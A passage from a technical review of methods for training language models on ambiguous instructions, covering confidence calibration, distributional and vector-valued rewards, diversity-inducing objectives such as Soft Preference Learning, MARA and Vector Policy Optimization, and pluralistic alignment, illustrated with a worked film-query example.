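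Disagreement among a model's samples doesn't show whether a question calls for a list of guesses at one correct answer or a list of several correct answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Many were of the form "name one person who received this award between these years". As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its confidence, measured by agreement among samples, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The model looked less certain because its samples were spread over several right answers. Adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers gave better confidence estimates on a mix of questions with different numbers of correct answers.

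Stated confidences are more informative if training has made them accurate. Puri and colleagues compared a model's confidence that its set of answers contained a right one with how often it did. On diagnosis, the Brier term reduced the average gap from 0.13 to 0.02. On the incomplete questions, the gap fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, although the set contained the right answer only about 27% of the time. For the top answer alone, the gap was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and one confidence. A list can therefore make the user too confident by suggesting that it includes every possibility.

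### Where listing stops working

An instruction can have too many readings to list. IntentRL stops at five, and Saparina and Lapata report that about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more, with a maximum of 41. Each open point also multiplies the number of readings. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, the user hasn't said how to measure performance, what counts as seniority or where to set the cut-off. With three options for each point, there would be 27 complete readings, but three questions would be enough to identify the intended one. Asking therefore scales better than listing every reading when an instruction leaves several independent points open.

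Berant and colleagues point out that even short lists of answers can be awkward on small screens and in spoken conversation. Their experiments also suggest that good lists are hard to produce. When the untrained Gemma model had to list several answers to every PACIFIC question, its score on ambiguous questions rose by only about 2 points, compared with 10 when it asked a clarifying question first. Its score on clear questions fell from 71.5 to 63.3. When a higher penalty per word changed whether listing was the best choice, their trained model made the right change in only 9% of cases on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC. Berant and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good lists among the training examples. Neither they nor Saparina and Lapata asked real users which format they preferred.

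Both IntentRL and multi-answer training on questions with several right answers also need data that records those answers, but most datasets record only one. PACIFIC, for example, pairs each ambiguous question with a single clarification and its answer, so Saparina and Lapata could not use it. The automatic search in *A²Search* partly solves this problem. People agreed with 96% of its new answers in a check of 100. But as with CLAIM, a reading that all five of the method's models miss stays out of the data, and training still penalises a model that gives it.

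Listing is least suitable when the response is an action. An agent can return two film lists, but if a user asks it to delete "the old branch" and two branches fit, it can't safely carry out both readings. It could instead prepare both commands, state what each would delete and wait for the user to choose. Saparina and Lapata similarly suggest offering the interpretations of ambiguous requests in general as multiple-choice options, with room for the user to write something else. Choosing takes the user an extra turn, but they can see what each reading would do before the agent acts.

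## Rewards that aim at a distribution over answers

Some methods work with distributions instead of changing a single response to ask a question or list several answers. The term "distributional reward" covers two different ideas. In one, the reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. In the other, each response still gets a single score, but developers change the objective so that the best possible policy spreads its probability over several answers. A policy trained with a range of scores can still give the same answer every time.

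### Reward models that output a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning. It estimates how much the value of a response varies with hidden context, such as the reading a rater had in mind. One version of the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The predicted probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

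$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and training fits these probabilities to the recorded choices. The other version outputs a histogram, with a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. It predicts a preference from the chance that a score drawn from one histogram beats a score drawn from the other, counting a tie as half.

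In the earlier film example, raters gave a value of 1 to the list for their own reading, 0 to the other list, and 0.8 to response C, which covers both readings or asks which one is meant. The correct histogram for A, the both-genres list, therefore has 60% of its weight at 1 and 40% at 0. B, the thrillers-only list, has the reverse, and C has all its weight at 0.8. These histograms exactly reproduce the raters' choices, in which A beats B, A beats C and C beats B, each 60% of the time. An ordinary reward model would rank A first but wouldn't show that A is useless to 40% of raters, as the histograms do.

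A developer can use this information to choose cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues rank responses by the 1% quantile, the score that only about 1% of the distribution lies below. That gives 0 for A and B and 0.8 for C, so C comes first. But raters who valued C at only 0.2 would make the same choices, so the cautious rule would still pick C even though A would be better on average. A rough rating of C by itself would distinguish the two cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels of this kind (good, normal or bad) to the version with means and deviations, because comparisons alone don't determine all of its values. For example, doubling every mean and every deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

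#### Measuring hidden context in a dataset

The same reward models give a summary figure for a whole dataset, the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}$$

The numerator measures how much average scores differ between responses. The last term measures how much a single response's score varies with the hidden context. For the three film responses, these are about 0.027 and 0.16, so $r^2$ is 0.14, and most of the variation comes from the raters' readings.

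Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness:

| Training data | $r^2$, mean and deviation | $r^2$, histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without labels | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of judgement lowered $r^2$ in both versions. The absolute values mean little on their own, since 0.53 is the value for mixed data in one column and for harmlessness alone in the other. A developer would need to compare the $r^2$ with that of a similar dataset without the suspected hidden context.

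The developers also repeated the test with prompts meant to trick chatbots. The standard reward model trained on mixed data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The new models did worse when they ranked responses by average score, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking by the 1% quantile reduced the rates to 20.3% for the first version and 13.4% for the histogram version. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was then about 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since predicting a range of scores did not help when the developers used only the average.

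#### What a wide or two-peaked score could signal

A wide range of scores might be a sign that a prompt has several readings. The closest test comes from *Diverging Preferences*, which found that standard reward models preferred one response over the other about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every rater's label, instead of the majority's, and had them output distributions. These models were better at identifying the pairs that raters disagreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

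This shows that such a model can detect disagreement but cannot identify its cause. Only about a fifth of the disagreements in the samples involved underspecified prompts, and 14% to 24% involved errors in the responses. A developer who investigated every wide score distribution would mostly find differences of taste.

Two peaks in the distribution of scores would be a more specific sign of two readings than a wide range. A model that predicts only a mean and deviation can't show two peaks, because a normal distribution has only one. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) remove this limit by generating scores with a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a score. Repeating this process produces a sample of scores whose distribution can have any shape. They compared these samples with repeated human ratings and found that distributions with several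 peaks became more common as people disagreed more.

Peaks can also have other causes. When the data contains only preferences, Wang and colleagues train on invented scores, which in their settings are 0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the rejected one. A mediocre response that beats some rivals and loses to others could therefore get two peaks even if all the raters agreed. Nobody appears to have checked whether the peaks for an ambiguous request match its readings. The clearest sign of a match would be the same raters liking A and rejecting B, but these models describe each response separately and don't record such links.

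### Objectives that favour a spread of answers

With the standard objective and β = 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters produces a policy that gives the both-genres query 98.3% of the time. Researchers have proposed several corrections that target different distributions and depend on different kinds of reward.

#### Soft Preference Learning: splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues give the KL penalty's two effects, rewarding spread and tying the policy to the reference model, a weight each:

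$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first $H$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high when it spreads its probability widely. The second is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy's responses are unlikely under the reference model. Setting α equal to β gives back the standard objective. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two responses, the best policy gives that response a probability proportional to

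$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\; p^{\,1/\alpha}$$

At α = 1 the exponent on $p$ disappears, and the policy matches the raters' shares apart from the influence of the reference model.

The table applies the formula to the film request. The first two columns of results cover a choice between A and B, and the last adds ten different faulty queries. Under the reference model, A and B are equally likely, and each faulty query is a tenth as likely as either. Raters prefer B to any faulty query 90% of the time.

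| Weights | A's share, even start | A's share, A starts at 10% | Total share of faulty queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 (standard) | 98.3% | 86.5% | Almost 0% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 69% | 59% | 2% |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 55% | 26% |
| α = 1, β = 1 (standard) | 60% | 14% | 4% |

The third row comes close to the raters' 60/40 split even when the reference model strongly favours B, which no single β would do for both starting points. But the faulty queries also return, because β is so much smaller than α that the reference model's tendency to avoid them hardly affects the result. The second row is a compromise, and Slocum and colleagues also got their best results between the standard setting and proportional representation.

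Spreading the probability doesn't correct a wrong ranking either. When C is one of the options, an ordinary reward model still ranks it below A. With α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy would give A 43% of the time, C 33% and B 25%. Its average utility would be 0.62, hardly better than the 0.61 under the standard objective and well below the 0.80 for always giving C.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with DPO sampled at higher temperatures. A higher temperature adds variety but soon produces nonsense. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity, and Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off in all nine pairings. It was still better in six of them when DPO also used filters that remove unlikely tokens.

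They also gave models up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and needed 84 to match DPO's result. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works. These tests measured differences in meaning, content and solutions, but not how often a model gives each reading of an instruction.

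#### MARA: raising the reward of unlikely good answers

Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), by GX-Chen and colleagues, addresses the problem that equally rewarded answers keep the odds they had under the reference model. It first sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

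$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]$$

while answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The bonus exactly offsets the anchor's head start, so the best policy gives all good answers the same probability.

In the earlier example, training kept the odds between two accepted queries at nine to one. The both-genres query is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the thrillers-only query gets an extra 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, which makes the two queries equally common in the target distribution.

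The result is 50/50 whatever share of users means each reading, so MARA can't aim at 60/40. The even split also requires the second reading, B, to pass the threshold. With a reward model that scores A 0.41 above B, a threshold below both scores gives an even split, while a threshold between them moves a policy that starts even to 98.3% A. If the reward comes from a stored answer that fits only the first reading, B scores zero and gets no bonus. For tasks without a check, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, so whether B passes could depend on the policy's other answers in that batch.

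MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of readings. If there were nine acceptable ways to write the both-genres query and one way to write the thrillers-only query, each of the ten would get a probability of 10%, and the both-genres reading would still appear 90% of the time.

In the experiment where Qwen2.5-3B had to output 1 or 2 at random, many MARA runs ended with a nearly even mix, whereas ordinary training had nearly always settled on one number. The gains on creative requests were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted how many functionally distinct answers the trained model gave. The average was 3.96 with GRPO, and 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of MARA, each with a standard error of about 0.25. An embedding-based measure of diversity showed no gain over GRPO. Both versions of MARA scored higher than GRPO for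 quality on a second reward model not used in training.

#### Inverse probability scaling: dividing by frequency

Sinha and colleagues change the reward to remove the drift toward answers that the policy already gives often. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of each outcome $o$ by its share $\hat p(o)$ of the sampled group:

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\hat p(o)}$$

A common outcome still receives more updates, but each update is proportionally weaker. Without a KL penalty, the policy converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

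Suppose GRPO samples eight correct queries for the film request, six for both genres and two for thrillers only. With ordinary rewards, all eight score 1, so training changes nothing. With the scaling, the six each score 1/0.75 = 1.33 and the two each score 1/0.25 = 4. After GRPO's usual rescaling, each of the six has a weight of −0.58 and each of the two has a weight of +1.73. The earlier example with a single stored answer had the same weights with opposite signs. Training now favours the rarer query until the two are equally common, but only when the rarer query appears in the group.

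The method could also aim for a 60/40 split if the rewards for A and B were 0.6 and 0.4, the shares of raters who prefer each. Ordinary reward-model scores wouldn't work, because only the differences between them are meaningful. Scores of 0.41 and 0 would give A all the probability. Adding 1 to both scores, which changes nothing in standard training, would give A 58%, and adding 10 would give it 51%.

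Inverse probability scaling lets developers choose what counts as the same outcome, which is a clear advantage for ambiguous requests. For the film request, they could run each query and group queries that return the same films. Two ways of writing the both-genres query would then share one frequency, and the correction would balance readings instead of query texts.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence. In one task, the model has to propose causal graphs that could have produced the same data. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that appeared among the trained model's samples. FlowRL is another training method designed to match probabilities to rewards.

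| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, and HypoSpace resembles the problem of multiple readings more closely than most diversity tests do, because the complete set of valid answers is known. But the result for causal graphs is sensitive to the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and a cap on how much rare outcomes can raise the reward, and the best recovered 43.9%. With groups of four, the method recovered only 17.6%, barely more than GRPO.

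If every answer in a group is worded differently, all the frequencies are equal and the scaling does nothing. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replace the exact count with a measure of crowding, representing each outcome as a point and dividing its reward by its summed similarity to all points in the group, including itself. In a navigation task with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO always ended up in just one of them, while the new method reached each about a quarter of the time. For language, the result would depend on how similarity is measured, and a measure based on wording could easily treat the two film queries as the same answer.

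#### Training separate modes

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different answers in different numbered roles. A line in the prompt, such as "You are role 3", selects the role. During training, six roles respond to the same prompt. Each response earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest other response, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's responses. Without the role line, the trained model gives one answer as usual.

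When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model. These results provide little evidence about readings, because any shade answers the request and the bonus relies on embeddings that may not separate the two film queries. The arrangement would still suit instructions with several readings. A model could use the common reading by default and give the others when the prompt selects them, though the user would need to know what each number stood for.

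### What a spread of answers does for the user

Suppose one of these methods works perfectly, so the policy gives the both-genres query 60% of the time and the thrillers-only query 40%, matching the shares of users who intend each. As with the earlier 70/30 split, this satisfies fewer users than always choosing the majority's reading would, 52% (0.36 + 0.16) compared with 60%. An even split, which MARA and inverse probability scaling with equal rewards aim for, satisfies 50%.

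Each user still gets a single list, with no indication that the request has another reading. Policies that spread probability over both readings pick the list at random, so a colleague who sends the same request may get a different one.

The comparison changes if the user or a program sends the request several times. The table shows the share of users for whom at least one response is right.

| Policy | 1 response | 2 responses | 5 responses |
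|---|---|---|---|
| Always both genres | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 98.3/1.7 (standard, β = 0.1) | 60% | 61% | 63% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 76% | 96% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 75% | 97% |

Five responses from a policy that spreads its answers across the readings will serve nearly every user, provided something picks out the right response. The user can pick it out if a program removes the duplicates and labels the rest. A single response listing both queries would serve every user, so repeated sampling is mainly useful for models that can't reliably produce such a list.

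Spreading answers across readings also makes ambiguity easier to detect. Five samples from the 60/40 policy disagree 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the standard policy. A program could therefore compare the queries' results and, when they differ, ask the user which reading they meant.

A developer who later wants to train the model to list or ask about both readings also needs both to appear in the model's samples. The thrillers-only query appears at least once in 13% of groups of eight samples under the standard policy and in 98% under the 60/40 policy. It is less certain that a spread also helps a model switch when the user names the other reading. Dierking and colleagues restored a model's ability to switch between opposing values without evening out its default, so a spread may not be necessary.

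### When disagreement is only noise

The case for matching a 60/40 split assumes that the raters chose deliberately, but mistakes can produce the same split. If 70% of raters read the budget as covering both genres, and a quarter of all choices are mistakes, the choices will split 60/40. They will also split 60/40 if all raters share one reading but choose the wrong response 40% of the time. In that case, a 60/40 policy gives 40% of users a list that nobody wants, while always following the majority satisfies everyone.

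A reward model that outputs a range of scores doesn't separate noise from different readings. Siththaranjan and colleagues include careless judgement in their definition of hidden context, so either can widen the range. Soft Preference Learning doesn't separate them either. It uses the same α for every prompt, so a value that preserves the second film reading also preserves raters' mistakes on prompts with only one reading. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise is one reason quality dropped at high values of α.

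Showing raters the same pair twice would help to separate deliberate choices from mistakes. Raters who chose deliberately would repeat their choice every time. If mistakes are independent, raters who make mistakes 25% of the time would repeat their choice 62.5% of the time, and raters who make them 40% of the time would repeat it 52% of the time. Repetition can't separate a rater's reading of the request from a stable taste, such as a preference for short answers, so developers could also ask raters to write down how they understood the request. This would take longer than a click, but the notes could also show which requests need a clarifying question or more than one answer.

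## Rewards kept as vectors

If developers know how raters understood a request, they can score each response separately for each reading instead of merging the judgements. The reward is then a vector with one component per reading. For the film request, the first component measures how well a response serves users who want the budget to apply to both genres, and the second how well it serves those who want it to apply only to thrillers. A, the both-genres list, scores (1, 0), and B, the thrillers-only list, scores (0, 1). This time, let C be a compromise that scores (0.6, 0.6), such as a list of every horror film and thriller with its budget, which users have to filter themselves.

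Ordinary training needs a single number, usually a weighted average. With equal weights, A and B each get 0.5 and C gets 0.6, so C is the best single answer, whereas A came first in raters' comparisons in the earlier example. The choice of weights still matters, because if they follow a 60/40 split among users, A and C tie at 0.6.

If C scores only (0.4, 0.4), A and B tie for the highest average at 0.5. As with other equally rewarded answers, which one the trained model produces then depends largely on the starting model. Averaging also hides the fact that A and B serve different people.

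### Scoring a set under many weightings

*Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO), published in May 2026, uses the components to reward a set of answers. The model writes several answers in one output, and each answer receives a reward vector. The algorithm then draws random weights for the components, finds the best answer under each weighting, and averages those best scores:

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_{y \in S} \; w \cdot r(y)\right]$$

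Here $S$ is the set of answers, $r(y)$ is the reward vector of answer $y$, and $w$ is a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Every such list is equally likely.

For the film request, the first reading has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$. A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$, and C always scores 0.6. In a set of A and B, the better answer averages 0.75. In a set of A and C, C is better until $w$ passes 0.6, after which A averages 0.8, so the better answer averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 overall. Two copies of C average 0.60. The table adds a weaker and a stronger compromise.

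| Set | C = (0.4, 0.4) | C = (0.6, 0.6) | C = (0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| C twice | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The paper calls a response supported if some weighting makes it the only best choice. According to one of its propositions, an optimal set contains every supported response if the output has room for them all. Otherwise, an optimal set fills every place with a different response, and at least one optimal set consists only of supported responses. This is because adding a missing supported response raises the score under the weightings where it is the only best choice, and random weights have a positive probability of being among them. Responses with the same reward vector count as one, so adding the both-genres query again in different SQL doesn't raise the score.

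Under any method that uses only weighted averages, some good compromises are never worth including. The paper's example is a response that scores (0.49, 0.49) alongside two others that score (1, 0) and (0, 1). The compromise is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other response improves on it for one reading without being worse for the other. But its weighted average is always 0.49, and one of the other two always scores at least 0.5, so the compromise never wins. The reward also ignores answers that never win, so if C scores 0.4 and the output has three places, a faulty query in the third place does not lower the reward.

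Random weights don't fully suit the film request, because each user means one reading or the other. At C = 0.8, the best pair is A and C, which leaves out the thrillers-only list. Using only the weightings (1, 0) and (0, 1) would fix this, because A and B would then earn 1, while A and C would earn 0.9. When each answer is simply right or wrong for each reading, the reward with these weightings is the same as the recall that IntentRL already uses. Keeping a vector is therefore most useful when an answer can partly serve several readings.

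### What Vector Policy Optimization achieved

The researchers tested VPO on four tasks whose rewards naturally have several components. In a maze task, a route can reach the gold or the diamonds within the step limit, but not both. The reward for MuSiQue's multi-step questions has components that score the supporting paragraphs the model cites and its final answer. EUREQA has one component for each of five hidden entities the model must identify, and ToolRL scores the format, tool names and arguments of function calls. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and with VPO they wrote three answers per output.

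The baselines separate VPO's components. One gives a single answer and uses random weights, and another gives three answers but uses fixed weights, as in the multi-answer training of Puri and colleagues. A third, best-of-k training, rewards single answers according to the best score in a group. The table shows the average score of the best of 30 candidates, using the fixed weights from GRPO training.

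| Training | Answers per output | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.714 | 0.423 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 1 | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| GRPO, random weights | 1 | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Best-of-k, fixed weights | 1 | 0.577 | 0.802 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Multi-answer, fixed weights | 3 | 0.436 | 0.633 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 3 | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

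Random weights and multiple answers worked better together than either did alone. VPO had the best score of any trained model on three tasks and nearly tied with best-of-k training on the fourth. In the maze, VPO did much better than the untrained model with three candidates (0.512 against 0.341) and about the same with ten, but with 30 the untrained model beat every trained one. VPO therefore limited how much training hurt long searches in the maze, but it did not improve on the untrained model in those searches.

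The researchers also measured reward diversity, which is the average distance between two candidates' reward vectors. They calculated each distance by adding up the differences on each component.

| Training | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one answer per output | 0.905 | 0.634 | 0.171 | 0.026 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.119 | 0.044 |
| Multi-answer, fixed weights | 0.187 | 0.814 | 0.526 | 0.308 |
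| VPO | 1.006 | 0.587 | 0.512 | 1.297 |

GRPO's maze routes all earned nearly the same vector, which explains why 30 of them were no better than three. High diversity isn't enough, because failed answers also add to it. On MuSiQue, multi-answer training with fixed weights had more diversity than VPO but a much lower best score. It is more informative to count the candidates that differed in their reward vectors and earned at least half the maximum score. A pool of 30 MuSiQue candidates contained an average of 0.88 of these for the untrained model, 1.09 for GRPO and 2.44 for VPO.

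Further tests on MuSiQue ruled out simpler explanations for VPO's advantage. GRPO with three times as many training samples still scored lower than VPO on the best of three, at 0.763 against 0.779. Sampling GRPO at higher temperatures raised its best of 30 only to 0.788, while VPO scored at least 0.847 at every temperature. Using more than four random weightings per prompt made little difference, but using only one lowered VPO's best of 30 from about 0.86 to 0.69. The researchers trained each method once per task, so small differences in the tables could be due to chance.

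VPO is less suitable when a user sees only one answer. In the temperature tests, a single MuSiQue answer scored about 0.66 with VPO and 0.735 with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, where each test case is a component of the reward vector, GRPO also solved more problems on the first attempt, but VPO overtook it with more attempts.

VPO showed no benefit on UltraFeedback, where a reward model scored qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The best of 50 responses scored 0.776 for VPO and 0.779 for GRPO. The quality scores had an average correlation of 0.95 across VPO's responses, so there was little to trade off. VPO should help more when an instruction has several readings, because a list that is right for one reading of the film request is wrong for the other.

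### Using the method for readings

VPO is designed to improve search under a known weighting and is explicitly not intended to serve users with different preferences. In its tests, a program scores every candidate with the known weights and keeps the best. No program can do this for the film request, since the weights depend on which reading the user meant. The user would have to choose from the whole set, which requires clear labels, and VPO's reward doesn't cover labels.

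Someone must also list the readings before each can have its own reward component. The stored queries in *AMBROSIA* could serve as components, and the number of components can vary between prompts, as it did on LiveCodeBench. For new requests, a model trained with Saparina and Lapata's method could propose pairs of interpretations and answers. But if the model missed a reading, an answer that fit only that reading would receive no reward, because no component would cover it.

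Finally, VPO still trains the model on one number for the whole set. It averages over the weightings before passing the result to GRPO, so the vector helps developers construct a better scalar reward but never reaches the learning algorithm. Every token in the output then gets the same credit. If an output contains the two correct film queries and a faulty one, training reinforces all three.

### Spreading readings across separate samples

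A set of answers can also come from separate outputs. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, draw $n$ samples from the policy and score them with several reward functions. Their method, ROSA, takes the highest score under each function and averages these scores, weighted by how likely each function is. They show that VPO's reward is a special case in which the random weights define the reward functions.

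For the film request, suppose 60% of users mean the both-genres reading and 40% the thrillers-only one. If the policy writes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, two samples earn on average

$$0.6\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] + 0.4\left[1-p^2\right]$$

This is highest at $p = 0.6$, so the best policy matches the users' shares. It also gives faulty queries no probability, whereas some reappeared under Soft Preference Learning when it matched the shares. Averaging the two reward functions for each sample separately would make the best policy always write A.

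The exact match depends on having two readings and two samples. With eight samples, the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive gives A only 51%, because the best policy then covers the rarer reading almost as often. With two samples and three readings that 50%, 30% and 20% of users mean, the best policy gives them 61%, 35% and 3%. A developer who wants the policy to match a population's shares would have to choose reward probabilities that account for this distortion.

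In the test most like a conflict between readings, a small model wrote sequences of whole numbers. One reward function gave 1 if every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if every number had the opposite parity. The other function reversed these scores, so the two rewards always averaged zero. The model learned nothing from ordinary training, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of sequence. In another test, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for correct mathematics answers in four ranges of length. With ROSA, the model produced answers in all four ranges without losing accuracy, though one of the long answers they print reaches the solution early and then mostly repeats itself.

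### Policies that take the weights as input

A model can also receive the weights in its prompt and give a single answer that reflects them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's request and train the model on the average of the rewards, weighted as the instruction specifies. Asked which animals to hunt for fun, their model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

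The result depends heavily on which weightings the model is trained on. Training mostly on balanced weightings worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness, but for humour against helpfulness it left the model with only a narrow range of trade-offs. The method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting the sampling toward the weightings on which the current model does worst. In tests with Llama 2 7B, on most tasks it matched or beat separate models trained for each weighting. Training took about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also train a single model to follow a user's stated trade-off.

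*Vector Policy Optimization* reports that this approach failed in the maze. A GRPO model with the weights in its prompt scored 0.205 on both the best of three and the best of six, whether the weights were fixed or random, so it had stopped responding to them. This baseline used one random weighting per training maze and none of MAESTRO's adjustments, so the result doesn't show that conditioning on weights fails in general.

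For the film request, the larger obstacle is that the user must state a preference. Someone who can ask for "100% thrillers only" could as easily reword the request, but a user who hasn't noticed the ambiguity won't do either. Default weights of 50/50 would produce the compromise or leave A and B tied. If a program had already found the readings, it could instead run the model once for each, giving that reading all the weight, and show the user both labelled lists. Stated weights make more sense for lasting preferences, such as how cautious an assistant should be.

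### One reward for each group of users

The components can also represent groups of people. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats combining the reward functions of different groups as the same mathematical problem as combining those of different objectives. Instead of a weighted average, developers can use the max-min objective, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. If they apply it to each response separately, C wins even at (0.4, 0.4), since A and B each give one group nothing. That weaker C would lose under any weighted average. It also loses if developers apply max-min to each group's average over many responses, because a policy that gives A and B equally often provides 0.5 to both groups.

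*MPO* (2025) reports that max-min and weighted-average training take a lot of compute and can be unstable, because they require several reward models and must balance competing goals. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) argues that max-min may not protect a minority group that contributes very little data, because the reward model for that group may be poor. It addresses this by using what the groups' preferences have in common. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a max-min objective at each step as an existing model generates its response.

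Most of these methods need to know which group or objective each judgement belongs to. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to recover the groups from unlabelled comparisons. They start with many candidate reward functions and put the comparisons in random order. They keep the candidates that rank the first pair correctly, test those on the next pair, and continue until one remains, skipping any pair that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Repeating this with new orders selects a varied set of reward functions, which they alter slightly and filter again.

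Unlike the separate score distributions in the previous section, a whole reward function can represent raters who like A and dislike B. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average of the recovered reward functions scored the harmful response higher on 17.6% of the trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for the standard reward model. A cautious ranking lowered this to 15.0%, slightly worse than the 13.4% for the best cautious model from Siththaranjan and colleagues.

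In principle, such a method could find components without anyone listing them, but it works best when a rater's hidden context stays the same from one comparison to the next. Raters often keep the same values and tastes, but they may change how they read instructions. For example, a person who applies the film budget to both genres may attach a similar phrase to only one noun in the next request. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested groups with stable preferences, such as favoring speed over safety in a robot's movements. Nobody appears to have tested whether the method can recover the readings of ambiguous instructions.

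## Pluralistic alignment: showing, following or matching different views

Developers have to decide how a model should handle disagreements about values, because asking what the user meant doesn't resolve them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three options. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. Its name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers from a view that someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

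*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, uses the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" as an illustration. It imagines that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access for cars. The three kinds of model might answer like this:

| Form | Answer | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
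| Overton | "Some residents want many more car-free streets. Others would add them but exempt buses, deliveries and disabled drivers. Others depend on driving and would change nothing." | The answer includes the views residents hold and no invented ones |
| Steerable, told to put people with limited mobility first | "Expand them only if people who can't walk far can still be dropped off at the door." | The answer follows that priority faithfully |
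| Distributional | "Yes, many more" in 50% of runs, "Yes, with exemptions" in 30%, "No" in 20% | The shares match those in a survey of residents |

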